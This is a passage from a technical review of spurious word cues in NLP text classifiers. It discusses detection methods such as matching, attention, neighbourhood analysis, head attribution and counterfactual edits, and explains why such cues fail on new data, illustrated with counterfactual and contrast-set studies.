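Ideally, one would replace each word in each sentence and ask people whether the label changes. That would take far too long, so Wang and Culotta look for sentences in the dataset that already resemble such replacements. For every sentence s that contains the word w, their program finds the sentence s* that lacks w but has the most similar surrounding words. It considers up to five words on each side and uses BERT to turn them into a vector. Two contexts count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The program then calculates the average treatment effect, a term from research on cause and effect:

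τ = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here y is 1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, and N is the number of sentences that contain w. The program matches "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. This pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2 to the sum for "refreshing". The pair that ends in "spielberg" and "kevin" contributes 1 − 1 = 0, because both sentences are positive. If most pairs for a word contribute zero, the word probably has no effect on the label.

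#### Poor matches

This only works if the matches are good. Suppose "Spielberg" occurs in 20 positive sentences and 2 negative ones, as in the earlier invented example. If every match has the same label as the original sentence, τ is correctly zero. But if the matches are no better than random sentences from a balanced dataset, their labels average zero, and τ is (20 − 2)/22, or about 0.82. The name then appears to have a large effect, although τ only reflects its correlation with positive labels.

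Wang and Culotta noticed a problem of this kind in their own data. Among their eight example words, which include "masterpiece" and "spielberg", those with the same direction of sentiment had similar treatment effects, but the genuine words tended to have closer matches. They therefore describe each word by several numbers, including its treatment effect, the similarity of its matches and its weight in the original model. A second logistic regression, the *word classifier*, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the word is spurious. It learns from words that people have labelled as spurious or genuine.

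In the word classifier for film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a larger coefficient (1.3) than the treatment effect (0.8). It isn't obvious why close matches should indicate a genuine word. Perhaps opinion words often occur in stock phrases, such as "it's refreshing to see", which are easy to match. In that case, the word classifier itself relies partly on a spurious correlation, and it might fail on texts where names also occur in stock phrases.

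The short context also adds noise, because the label belongs to the whole sentence. "It's rare to see a movie that" can continue with praise or criticism, so the difference between the labels of the "refreshing" and "rare" sentences may come from words outside the part the program compared. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise, but a word that occurs only a few times has few pairs.

#### How well does the word classifier work?

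Wang and Culotta tested the word classifier on film reviews, Kindle reviews and two collections of toxic and harmless messages. They measured its success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen spurious word gets a higher spuriousness score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last column of the table shows the AUC when the word classifier was trained on the other dataset for the same task, such as Kindle reviews when the test was on film reviews.

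| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

Wang and Culotta say that 200 to 300 labelled words are enough. They used about that many for the reviews, but only 113 and 117 for the toxicity datasets. They also write that the result for tweets was 6 per cent worse when the word classifier was trained on another dataset, and they attribute this to the quality of the tweets. But their table shows an increase, from 0.686 to 0.744. With so few words, chance could easily explain a difference of this size.

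Trained only on Kindle words, the word classifier gave high spuriousness scores to "spielberg", "culture", "russian" and "cinema" in the film reviews, and lower scores to "refreshing", "heartbreaking", "wonderful" and "fun". Its labels differed from the human ones for "unique" and "ages". Wang and Culotta attribute many of the errors to genuine words that are too rare to have good matches.

An AUC between 0.66 and 0.82 is good enough to sort a list for a person to check, but not to delete words automatically. For 366 words, a word classifier may not be necessary, since the two annotators rarely disagreed and could probably label the rest in an afternoon. The method is more useful when someone can reuse the same labelled words across many datasets.

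### Comparing two datasets

BERT has no such weights, so Wang and colleagues use attention scores. BERT adds a special token to every text, and the classifier predicts from that token's final vector. The attention scores in the last layer show how much each word contributes to this vector. The method has three steps and needs no labelled words.

The first step is to average each word's attention-based scores over the dataset. A rare word can get a high average from a single unusual sentence, so the method includes a penalty for rarity:

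importance(t) = log(average score of t) − rarity penalty(t)

This gives a list of words that seem important to the model. Many will be genuine, since a good sentiment model should use "wonderful" and "boring".

The second step is to calculate each word's importance in another dataset for the same task and subtract it:

difference(t) = importance in the first dataset − importance in the second

"Wonderful" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, so its difference should be small. "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews and should have a large difference. But "delicious" also has a large difference between restaurant and film reviews, although it is a genuine cue. Step two therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from an opinion word that people use only about food.

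The third step tries to separate them by replacing each remaining word with words of similar meaning. If "bread" becomes "loaf", a restaurant review should express the same opinion as before. Wang and colleagues compare the model's accuracy on the original and the changed sentences:

drop(t) = accuracy with t − accuracy with replacements for t

A large drop suggests that the model relied on the word "bread" rather than on the sentence's meaning. Replacing "delicious" with "tasty" should cause only a small drop, because the model has probably learned that both words are favourable. The first two steps narrow down the candidates, and the third tests their effect on the model.

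#### What the annotators found

Human annotators judged whether the words at the top of each list were really shortcuts. *Precision* is the share that they accepted. For the first ten words, it was:

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Yelp | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Amazon kitchen goods | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The zero for SST-2 after the first step means that the annotators judged none of the ten most important words to be shortcuts, which is a good result for a sentiment classifier. The later steps make the lists more useful, but six of the final ten words for SST-2 were still false alarms. Each figure is based on only ten words, so a single word changes it by 0.10.

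These figures also depend on the annotators' intuition about which words ought to matter. They don't show that the accepted words cause BERT to make mistakes, or how many shortcuts the method missed. Nobody has a complete list of shortcuts, and a program could get perfect precision by finding ten and missing a thousand.

#### Where the method can fail

High attention to a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word influences the prediction. Eshuijs and colleagues point to earlier research which found that redundant information can distort attention scores. The scores also don't show whether a token's information favours "positive", "negative" or neither. Attention can still be useful, since the most important head in Eshuijs and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment attended more to the planted actor's name than to random names.

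The formula in the first step has a more basic problem. The average score can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Wang and colleagues don't explain in their published description how they handle words with negative averages. If their program drops these words, the first step could miss some shortcuts. The words it does find may still be valid, since the annotators checked those separately.

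The second step also assumes that the second dataset doesn't contain the same shortcut. *UNMASK* argues that this is rarely true when the makers of both datasets collected their examples in the same way. Crowd workers wrote contradictions with "never" and "nobody" for both SNLI and MultiNLI, so comparing one with the other could make these words look genuine. "Seagal" correlates with negative labels in at least three collections of film reviews. Comparing two of them might make his name look genuine too, but a comparison with restaurant reviews probably wouldn't.

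The replacement step works badly for names, because "Spielberg" has no synonyms and other directors have reputations of their own. It can also fail for ordinary words. If "loaf" replaces "bread" in "the bread basket was empty", the model may change its prediction because the new sentence is odd. Finding out how often this happens would require checking a sample of the edited sentences.

### Watching a word change its neighbours

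In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to do without the labelled words that Wang and Culotta need and the second dataset that Wang and colleagues need. They compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, assuming that the original model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts in the labelled data.

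They enter one word at a time into RoBERTa and average the last layer's vectors. They then find the words with the most similar vectors, called the word's *nearest neighbours*. Before fine-tuning, neighbours often have related meanings or similar spellings. If a word gains neighbours that express praise or criticism after fine-tuning, the model may have begun to treat it as a word of opinion.

To test this, Chew and colleagues filtered a sample of Amazon reviews so that every training review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. After fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" changed from words such as "film", "music" and "picture" to words such as "flawed" and "disappointing". The neighbours of "book" changed from words such as "library" and "store" to words such as "perfect" and "remarkable". The change was weaker but still occurred when only 80 or 90 per cent of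 the reviews followed the pattern.

They measure the change with a *spurious score*:

score(w) = (1/K) Σ |f*(bᵢ) − f*(aᵢ)|

The words b₁ to b_K are the K = 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning, and a₁ to a_K are the nearest neighbours afterwards. The reference classifier f* gives the probability that a word is positive. If the old neighbours have probabilities near 50 per cent and the new ones near 5 per cent, the score is about 45 percentage points.

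"Movie" scored 67.4 for the model trained on filtered reviews and 0.09 for the model trained on unfiltered reviews. "Film", which was not a planted shortcut, scored 0.03 for both models. The method can therefore detect a strong planted shortcut if researchers have a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data.

#### Spielberg's neighbours

Chew and colleagues also examined "spielberg" in SST-2, without changing the data. They report a "bias ratio" of 0.92, which means that 92 per cent of the training examples with his name are positive. This partly fills a gap in the original illustration by showing how often the name goes with praise in a dataset on which Wang and colleagues trained BERT. The figure is very close to the invented ratio of 20 to 2, but Chew and colleagues don't say how many examples contain the name. SST-2 also isn't independent of the data Wang and Culotta used, because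 it comes from the same Rotten Tomatoes sentences and includes fragments of them as separate examples.

Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "spielberg" in RoBERTa were mostly words that looked like it, such as "spiegel", "rosenberg" and "iceberg". Afterwards they included "exquisite", "dedicated", "important" and "remarkable". This is better evidence about a modern language model than a logistic regression weight, because fine-tuning changed how RoBERTa represented the name, in the direction one would expect from the labels.

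Chew and colleagues put "spielberg" into the model on its own, so their result doesn't show that the name changes predictions for whole reviews. A model could represent the isolated name as favourable and still classify "Spielberg made a tired film" correctly, because the other words would alter the name's vector or outweigh it. To find out, they would need to swap the name in complete reviews.

In comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, "Canada" had a bias ratio of 0.94. Its neighbours changed from "Spain", "Australia" and "Italy" to "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "stupid". It was also at the top of the dataset's list of suspicious words. Few people would think to check a country's name for a shortcut, which is a good reason to have a program search the whole vocabulary.

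#### Detection without an unbiased reference

Ordinary datasets don't come with a clean reference classifier to use as f*, so Chew and colleagues use the model they have just fine-tuned on the suspect data. This makes the score somewhat circular. For example, the neighbours of "black" before fine-tuning included "white", "brown" and "racist". If the fine-tuned model has wrongly learned to treat "white" as toxic too, some of these old neighbours will get high toxicity scores, and the change for "black" will appear smaller than it is.

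Annotators accepted the following shares of the words with the highest scores:

| Method and dataset | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chew and colleagues, SST-2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Chew and colleagues, Jigsaw | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Chew and colleagues, Amazon | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues, SST-2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

On SST-2, the new method did better than Wang and colleagues' method without needing a second dataset. The difference is only two words among the first ten, but about ten among the first fifty. Chew and colleagues describe the two methods' precision as similar, which is a sensible reading if different people judged the two lists.

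About half the words were false alarms, perhaps because fine-tuning on sentiment has to separate opposites such as "good" and "bad". Language models often place these words close together because they occur in similar sentences. Separating them can give a genuine word new neighbours and therefore a high spurious score, as happened with "movie". The annotators also counted "not" as spurious for SST-2, although no sentiment classifier should ignore it.

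### Tracing the influence of a name inside GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues found that a few late attention heads in GPT-2 carry much of the influence of actors' names. Their detector, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), builds on this finding and scores each token for its part in the process.

The program first selects the heads whose output clearly favours one of the two labels. For each token i, it then adds up the following product over the selected heads:

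HTA(i) = Σ (attention to i) × (label preference in what the head would copy from i)

The second factor is missing from a method that looks only at attention. Suppose a head has an attention score of 0.40 for a full stop and 0.15 for "Sandler". By attention alone, the full stop seems more important. But if the information from the full stop moves the score towards "negative" by 0.1, and that from "Sandler" by 4, the products are 0.04 and 0.60. The name has fifteen times as much influence through this head. (These numbers are invented.)

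To test the detector, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted two names into each, one at a time. One was the name of the actor who had appeared only in negative training reviews, and the other was random. A good detector should give the actor's name a higher score. The researchers compared HTA with two older methods. LIME changes many words in a text and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Integrated Gradients measures how the prediction changes as the input gradually moves from a neutral baseline to the real text.

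HTA and LIME separated the two kinds of names about equally well by AUC, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA scored higher on Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A larger d makes it easier to choose a threshold from only a few known examples. HTA was also much faster, because it needs one run of the model per text, while the version of LIME tested needed 3,000.

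This test is easier than a real search for shortcuts, because Eshuijs and colleagues knew where the name was in every review and only had to tell a planted name from a random one. They also tested only one kind of shortcut. In an ordinary review, HTA also gives high scores to words such as "good", because the model uses them. HTA therefore helps show which words the model uses, but a person still has to decide which of them are spurious.

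Because GPT-2 reads from left to right, it can be hard to say which words form the cue. For the rating "4/10", HTA gave a higher score to "10" than to "4", because the rating isn't clear until the second number. The same would probably happen with "New York Subway", because the vector for "Subway" can also contain information from "New York". A high score for "Subway" wouldn't show whether the cue was that word or the whole trigram.

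Punctuation poses a similar problem. A model may store its overall classification of a sentence in the vector of the full stop. HTA could then give the full stop a high score even though the model had used every word. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this and say further research would have to trace where the information in such a token came from.

### Removing a pattern to test its effect

*UNMASK* (August 2026) first searches a dataset for patterns that correlate with a label, then tests whether a trained model depends on them. It doesn't need a person to supply a list of suspicious words. The main experiment used 5,000 training pairs from MultiNLI and tested BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-4o proposed the patterns, and Qwen3-32B, another language model, helped check them.

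GPT-4o received the texts in small batches, without their labels, and proposed patterns that recurred in them. It wrote each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, so every text gets exactly the same test. For instance, one pattern is true if the hypothesis contains a negation such as "never", "not" or "isn't". Running the code is more reliable than asking a language model whether a pattern is present. Qwen3-32B's answers matched the code's in 93.9 per cent of cases overall, but in only 84.8 per cent when a pattern combined several conditions.

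#### From 625 patterns to ten

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The program then calculated an *odds ratio* to measure how strongly each one correlated with a label. For example, when a hypothesis contained a negation, the odds of a contradiction were about 53 to 47. Without one, they were about 28 to 72. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a ratio of roughly 2.9.

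To guard against chance correlations, the program searched 70 per cent of the examples, corrected for the number of tests, and repeated the test on the other 30 per cent. From the patterns that passed both times, it selected ten that were strong, common and different from one another. They included several versions of word overlap, the negation pattern, and hypotheses much longer than their premises. Researchers had found largely the same cues years earlier, so the search works for strong and frequent patterns.

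#### Does the model use them?

One could look for examples that contain the pattern and for which the model wrongly predicts the pattern's usual label. If BERT often predicts "contradiction" for pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, it may be relying on the negation. *UNMASK* uses this as a first check, and all ten patterns passed it for both BERT and RoBERTa. But such errors don't prove that the pattern causes the predictions.

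The stronger test uses counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. The experimenters then compare the model's probability for the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

Suppose BERT gives a pair with "never" an 80 per cent probability of contradiction, and gives an edited pair without a negation 70 per cent. Then Δp is −10 percentage points. The two pairs have the same correct label, so the fall suggests that the model relied on the negation. *UNMASK* counts a pattern as used if the average fall is more than 3 points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

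By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negations lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8. The results were the same for three separately trained copies of each model. RoBERTa learned from the same labelled data as BERT, so a correlation in the data isn't enough to predict which model will use it.

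The pattern that neither model seemed to use had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. It required "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. *UNMASK* presents it as a strong correlation that a model doesn't exploit, but the evidence for this is weak because the experiment had only 27 usable pairs. The average fall was 7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that BERT supposedly did use. With so few pairs, the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that large, so it is not yet known whether the models use this pattern.

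Faulty edits can also affect the result. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted edits for inference and found that 45 had kept the correct label. Some of the other five softened the text, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". After such an edit, a lower probability of contradiction may be correct rather than a sign of a shortcut. An error rate of 10 per cent probably can't explain an average fall of 15 points, but it could explain part of a smaller one.

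An edit can also remove several patterns at once. For example, "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis form one pattern, but "never" is also a negation, which is another. In such cases, GPT-4o normally removed all the verified patterns together. The measured change is then the effect of the whole edit, and the effect of any one pattern may be smaller.

#### Insults and identity terms

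The method also found ten patterns in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Six contained names of demographic groups, such as religious or ethnic ones. Removing these lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by more than 40 points. Ranking single words by their correlation with the label had produced ten insults and no group names. The broader search has a clear advantage here because group names are the terms most likely to make a classifier flag harmless comments.

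The 40-point falls probably overstate the effect of identity terms alone, because the same edits could also remove insults. A stricter test removed one pattern and left the others in place. For BERT, nine of the ten patterns passed, all except a pattern of interjections. So BERT seems to use the identity terms, but the size of their separate effect is less certain.

The largest fall, about 67 points for BERT, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". These are surely genuine cues for toxicity, even if context can make them harmless. *UNMASK* lists them as spurious features because its process finds words that correlate with the label and then tests whether the model uses them, not whether they are irrelevant to the label. A person still has to decide from the list that "idiot" should count and "Muslim" shouldn't.

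#### Why the sentiment test found nothing

*UNMASK* found ten patterns in each of two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, with average odds ratios of about 5. Only five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDb patterns occurred often enough to test. BERT used none of these by the study's standard, which at first seems reassuring about "Spielberg". On average, removing a pattern changed the predicted probability by 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDb, far below the 3-point threshold.

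But the patterns were lists of words such as "great", "excellent", "bad" and "worst". *UNMASK* says in its appendix that the model has learned to ignore these correlations, which is hard to believe of a classifier that labels 92 per cent of IMDb reviews correctly. The main text instead says that sentiment words correlate with the label because they express it. This is a good reason not to call them spurious, but it doesn't explain why removing them made so little difference.

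The requirement to keep the label probably explains it. If GPT-4o removes "excellent" from a favourable review, it has to keep the review favourable, perhaps by writing "first-rate" instead. BERT then still has a word of praise to use and makes the same prediction. The test therefore shows only that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words when the edited review still expresses the opinion, and words of praise may still affect the prediction. The result also comes from a single trained copy of BERT, so it is less certain than the result for inference.

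None of the patterns was the name of a director or an actor, so the zeros don't rule out "Spielberg" as a spurious word. *UNMASK* would also have had difficulty finding the name. If it occurs in 0.2 per cent of sentences, a sample of 5,000 contains it about ten times. GPT-4o received only 40 texts in each batch, so the name would rarely appear twice in a batch and GPT-4o would be unlikely to propose it as a pattern. Even if it did, the 30 per cent of examples used for the second check would contain the name about three times. Three sentences would all be positive by chance one time in eight, which is far too often for the name to pass the check.

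A pattern that covers many names, like the groups that Friedman and colleagues found in IMDb reviews, would have a better chance. Once there are enough reviews to test, names are better suited to counterfactual edits than words of praise are. GPT-4o can replace "Spielberg" with an unfamiliar name and leave the rest of the review unchanged, whereas to remove "excellent" from a favourable review, it has to find another way to express approval.

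## Why do word cues fail on new data?

A spurious cue helps a classifier on texts where the cue agrees with the label and misleads it on texts where it doesn't. Accuracy on a new collection therefore depends on how many texts of each kind the collection contains. If m is the share of examples in the majority group, then

accuracy = m × (majority-group accuracy) + (1 − m) × (minority-group accuracy)

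This is only a weighted average, but it means that accuracy can fall a long way without any change in the classifier.

### One classifier, two collections

Take an invented bag-of-words classifier that gives "Spielberg" a weight of 2, and apply it only to reviews that name him. The other words move the score too. In every 100 reviews, whether positive or negative, they do the following:

- in 60, they move the score by 3 towards the correct label
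- in 30, they move it by 1 towards the correct label
- in 10, perhaps because of irony, they move it by 1 towards the wrong label

In a positive review, the name adds 2 toward the correct label. The totals are 5, 3 and 1, so the classifier gets all 100 reviews right. In a negative review, the name adds 2 toward the wrong label. The totals are 1, −1 and −3, so the classifier gets only the 60 plainly worded reviews right.

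A classifier might correctly label 100 per cent of the positive reviews that name Spielberg but only 60 per cent of the negative ones. If 95 per cent of these reviews are positive, its accuracy on them is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 = 98 per cent. In a collection where only half are positive, its accuracy with the same weights is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 per cent, which is 18 points lower.

The original test set does not reveal the problem, because after a random split the reviews that name Spielberg are still 95 per cent positive. Of 1,000 such reviews in the test set, about 50 are negative, and the classifier gets 20 of those wrong. Few people would examine 20 errors in a classifier that is 98 per cent accurate. A classifier with no weight on the name would score 90 per cent on either group, so a developer who compared the two on this test set would choose the one that uses the name, which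 does worse on the new collection.

*Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in which BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, was used to find statements that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). The researchers also fitted a much simpler model to word counts and surface patterns, such as how close together the proteins' names are. Its agreement with the correct labels was 0.54 in the training set and 0.55 in the test set, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Randomly splitting the data had evidently put the same patterns in both sets. A version of the simpler model fitted to BioBERT's predictions agreed with those predictions more closely, at 0.73, which suggests that BioBERT relied on similar patterns.

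On the test set, 62.5 per cent of BioBERT's positive predictions were right. When experts checked 30 confident positive predictions on new abstracts, only 6 (20 per cent) were right. Elangovan and colleagues suspect that surface patterns caused the drop. They argue that calling the new abstracts "out-of-distribution" doesn't explain it, since almost any text fits that description.

However, a change in the share of true statements could have had a similar effect. In the test set, 12.5 per cent of the protein pairs were true. Judging by the published counts, BioBERT found 15 of the 44 true pairs and wrongly accepted 9 of the 308 false ones. At those error rates, if only 2 per cent of the new pairs were true, about 20 per cent of its positive predictions would be right. The experts checked only confident predictions, which should have been right more often, so the change in share is probably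 not the whole explanation.

### When the cue disappears, weakens or reverses

The next table applies the invented classifier to four collections and compares it with one that gives the name no weight.

| Collection | Positive share of reviews naming Spielberg | Accuracy with weight 2 | Accuracy with weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 98% | 90% |
| Cue weakened | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Cue reversed | 5% | 62% | 90% |
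| Cue absent | no reviews name him | 90% | 90% |

Restaurant reviews never mention Spielberg, so on them the classifier only loses the benefit it got from the name, which is 8 points in this example. The real loss could be larger, because training gives other words less weight when a name already helps predict the label. A classifier trained without the name might have learned more from those words.

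A name with no connection to the verdict lowers accuracy compared with having no name at all, even though it points the right way half the time. When it agrees with the label, it corrects the predictions for only the 10 ironic reviews, but when it contradicts the label, it makes the predictions for the 30 mildly worded ones wrong. Opinion words usually point in the right direction, so more correct predictions than wrong ones lie close to the dividing line, where a push in a random direction can change them.

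Accuracy falls most when the correlation reverses, because nearly every review then belongs to the group on which the classifier does worst. This would happen with reviews of a bad Spielberg film. A classifier that relied on the name alone would do even worse, with its accuracy falling from 95 per cent to 5.

The effect on overall accuracy also depends on how common the cue is. If 0.2 per cent of reviews name Spielberg, a fall from 98 to 62 per cent on those reviews lowers overall accuracy by 0.07 points. A site that sorts all films wouldn't notice, but a studio whose bad film is the subject of those reviews might. Overall accuracy falls sharply only when a common cue fails, such as negation in sentence pairs, or when many rare cues fail together.

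### When it pays to use the cue

If new reviews come from the same source, using the name still improves accuracy. In the invented example, it raises accuracy whenever more than 75 per cent of the reviews naming Spielberg are positive, because at 75 per cent the classifier scores 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90 per cent, the same as without the name. If the share drops from 95 to 80 per cent, the classifier still scores 92 per cent. A developer who cares only about average accuracy and has good reason to expect a similar mixture should let the classifier use the name.

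When Wang and Culotta removed spurious words from their classifier of real film reviews, its AUC on the majority group fell by about 20 points. The AUC for both groups together also declined gradually, because the majority group was larger.

Whether the mixture will last depends on what produced the correlation. Critics may well keep disliking Steven Seagal's films, but the habits of the crowd workers who wrote one dataset may not appear in other data. Even a cue that still works on average can produce errors that fall mostly on one class. When the mixture is 95 per cent positive, all of the invented classifier's mistakes are on negative reviews, and it labels 40 per cent of those as positive.

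### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

Researchers can test a reversed cue, such as "Spielberg" in a negative review, by editing existing reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDb reviews. Each new version had to express the opposite verdict, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic. The resulting 2,440 pairs of reviews included 1,707 for training and 488 for testing.

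The workers who edited the reviews to flip their labels had little reason to change a director's name or a film's genre. Those words stayed in the review, so a cue that matched 95 per cent of the original labels matches 5 per cent of the new ones. In a training set with both versions, the cue matches exactly half the labels, so it doesn't help predict them.

The table gives accuracy on original reviews, then on revised ones. The support vector machine (SVM), like logistic regression, learns one weight per word. The Bi-LSTM is an older type of neural network.

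| Classifier | Trained on 1,700 originals | Trained on 3,400 originals | Trained on 1,700 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 / 51.0 | 85.1 / 54.3 | 83.7 / 87.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 / 47.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 86.1 / 91.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 / 55.7 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 81.5 / 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 / 82.2 | 90.2 / 86.1 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

The two word-count models did about as well as guessing on the revised reviews. Training on more reviews from the same source did little to help naive Bayes, which still scored only 42.8 per cent after training on 19,000 originals. This would be expected if more data doesn't change how strongly each word is associated with a label. BERT lost only 5 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text was varied enough to break some of these associations.

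Training on both versions removed most of the problem, though BERT scored 1.7 points lower on original reviews than after training on the same number of originals alone. But it scored higher on other collections that no worker had rewritten, by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. The Bi-LSTM gained 8 to 17 points on these collections, so the benefit wasn't limited to text edited in the workers' style.

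The style of the revised reviews complicates the results, though. An SVM trained only on revised reviews scored 91.2 per cent on revised reviews and 58.3 per cent on originals. A word-count model could therefore learn to classify the revised reviews, but they seem to have had their own vocabulary. Workers often inserted plain words such as "great", "best" and "bad", and BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3 per cent of the time.

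A more direct test for spurious cues was to delete every passage that a worker had edited from the original training reviews and leave the test reviews whole. The remaining training text should fit either a positive or a negative verdict. Trained on this text, the SVM, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM still scored between 58 and 60 per cent, while BERT scored 49.2, no better than guessing. The cues probably included "romantic", which had a large positive weight in the linear models, and "horror" and "minutes", which had negative ones.

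An advantage of ten points over guessing seems too small to explain the SVM's whole fall from 80 to 51 per cent. Part of the fall may come from genuine words of praise that workers left in place but undercut with sarcasm, because a model that only counts words can't detect sarcasm.

#### When only the premise changes

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit SNLI sentence pairs. In one experiment, workers kept each hypothesis and wrote two new premises, one for each label the original pair didn't have. Any word cue in the hypothesis that correctly predicted the original label was therefore wrong on the new pairs. A Bi-LSTM that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.0 per cent on the original pairs and 15.4 per cent on the new ones, well below the one in three expected from guessing.

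A model that uses only the hypothesis must give the same answer whenever the hypothesis is the same. If that answer is right for the original pair, it is wrong for both new pairs, and if it is wrong for the original, it is right for one of the two. A model that is 69 per cent accurate on the original pairs is wrong on 31 per cent of them, so its accuracy on the new pairs should be about half that, or 15.5 per cent. BERT was given both sentences and fine-tuned on all 500,000 original pairs, but its accuracy still fell from 90.4 to 54.3 per cent.

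### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers who knew the datasets well edited test examples to make contrast sets. A contrast set consists of small variations on one test example, usually with a different correct label. The researchers did not tailor these variations to any model's mistakes.

Datasets have gaps that can hide a classifier's reliance on word cues. If almost no entailed hypothesis in SNLI contains "sleeping", a classifier can treat the word as a sign of contradiction without being tested on the sentences that would expose the mistake. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the gap in both the training set and the test set. Nobody can fill every gap, but a person can take one test example and write some of the missing sentences that resemble it.

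BERT's accuracy was 93.8 per cent on the original IMDb test reviews and 84.2 per cent on 488 reviews edited by experts. The edited reviews were hardly more difficult for people. When the researchers tested themselves on at least 100 reviews of each kind, they scored 94.3 per cent on the originals and 93.9 per cent on the edited versions. BERT's drop was about twice as large as on reviews revised by crowd workers, where a version trained on 19,000 original reviews fell from 93.2 to 88.3 per cent. The drop was perhaps larger because the experts made subtler edits.

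Gardner and colleagues also measured *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. BERT's consistency on the IMDb reviews was 77.8 per cent. If the 93.8 per cent applies to the same 488 originals, BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong, so it got exactly one wrong in about 22 per cent of the pairs. Because the two versions have opposite labels, BERT gave both the same label in those pairs. It may have relied on words the editors left unchanged, or missed a subtle edit.

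A contrast set can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can write every possible variation. Writing 1,000 examples takes one person about a week. Results differ widely between tasks, so the IMDb figures are a poor guide to other datasets. On DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, a model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on the contrast set.

### What pretrained models learn from counterexamples

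Pretraining alone may not explain BERT's smaller losses. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that a pretrained model's robustness to spurious cues depends heavily on the few training examples that contradict them. In MultiNLI, they counted 727 pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. These pairs contradict the word-overlap cue in the same way that negative reviews naming Spielberg contradict the link between his name and positive reviews.

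Researchers ranked the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap. Then they fine-tuned the models again and tested them on HANS, where half the pairs contradict the overlap rule. As a control, they removed the same number of pairs at random.

Removing random pairs had no noticeable effect, but removing more of the high-overlap pairs lowered accuracy on HANS. When removals reached 6.4 per cent, apparently of the whole training set, most pretrained models did no better than guessing, though the largest RoBERTa model did slightly better. That would be about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so the models probably also learned from pairs with partial overlap.

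This seems to contradict the earlier finding that a large network can memorize the exceptions. But accuracy on high-overlap pairs also rose on validation data, which the models hadn't trained on. Memorization alone wouldn't explain that, so the models had learned something general from the rare examples.

How many counterexamples a model needs depends on the task. Quora's question pairs include 247 that use exactly the same words but aren't paraphrases. PAWS is a test made of similar pairs, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. Pretraining gave little help on PAWS, and BERT scored 36.1 per cent, against 40.6 for a version without pretraining. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, accuracy still rose slowly and only approached 90 per cent, whereas it quickly reached 100 with as many HANS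 pairs. The PAWS sentences are on average more than twice as long as the HANS ones and have a more complex structure.

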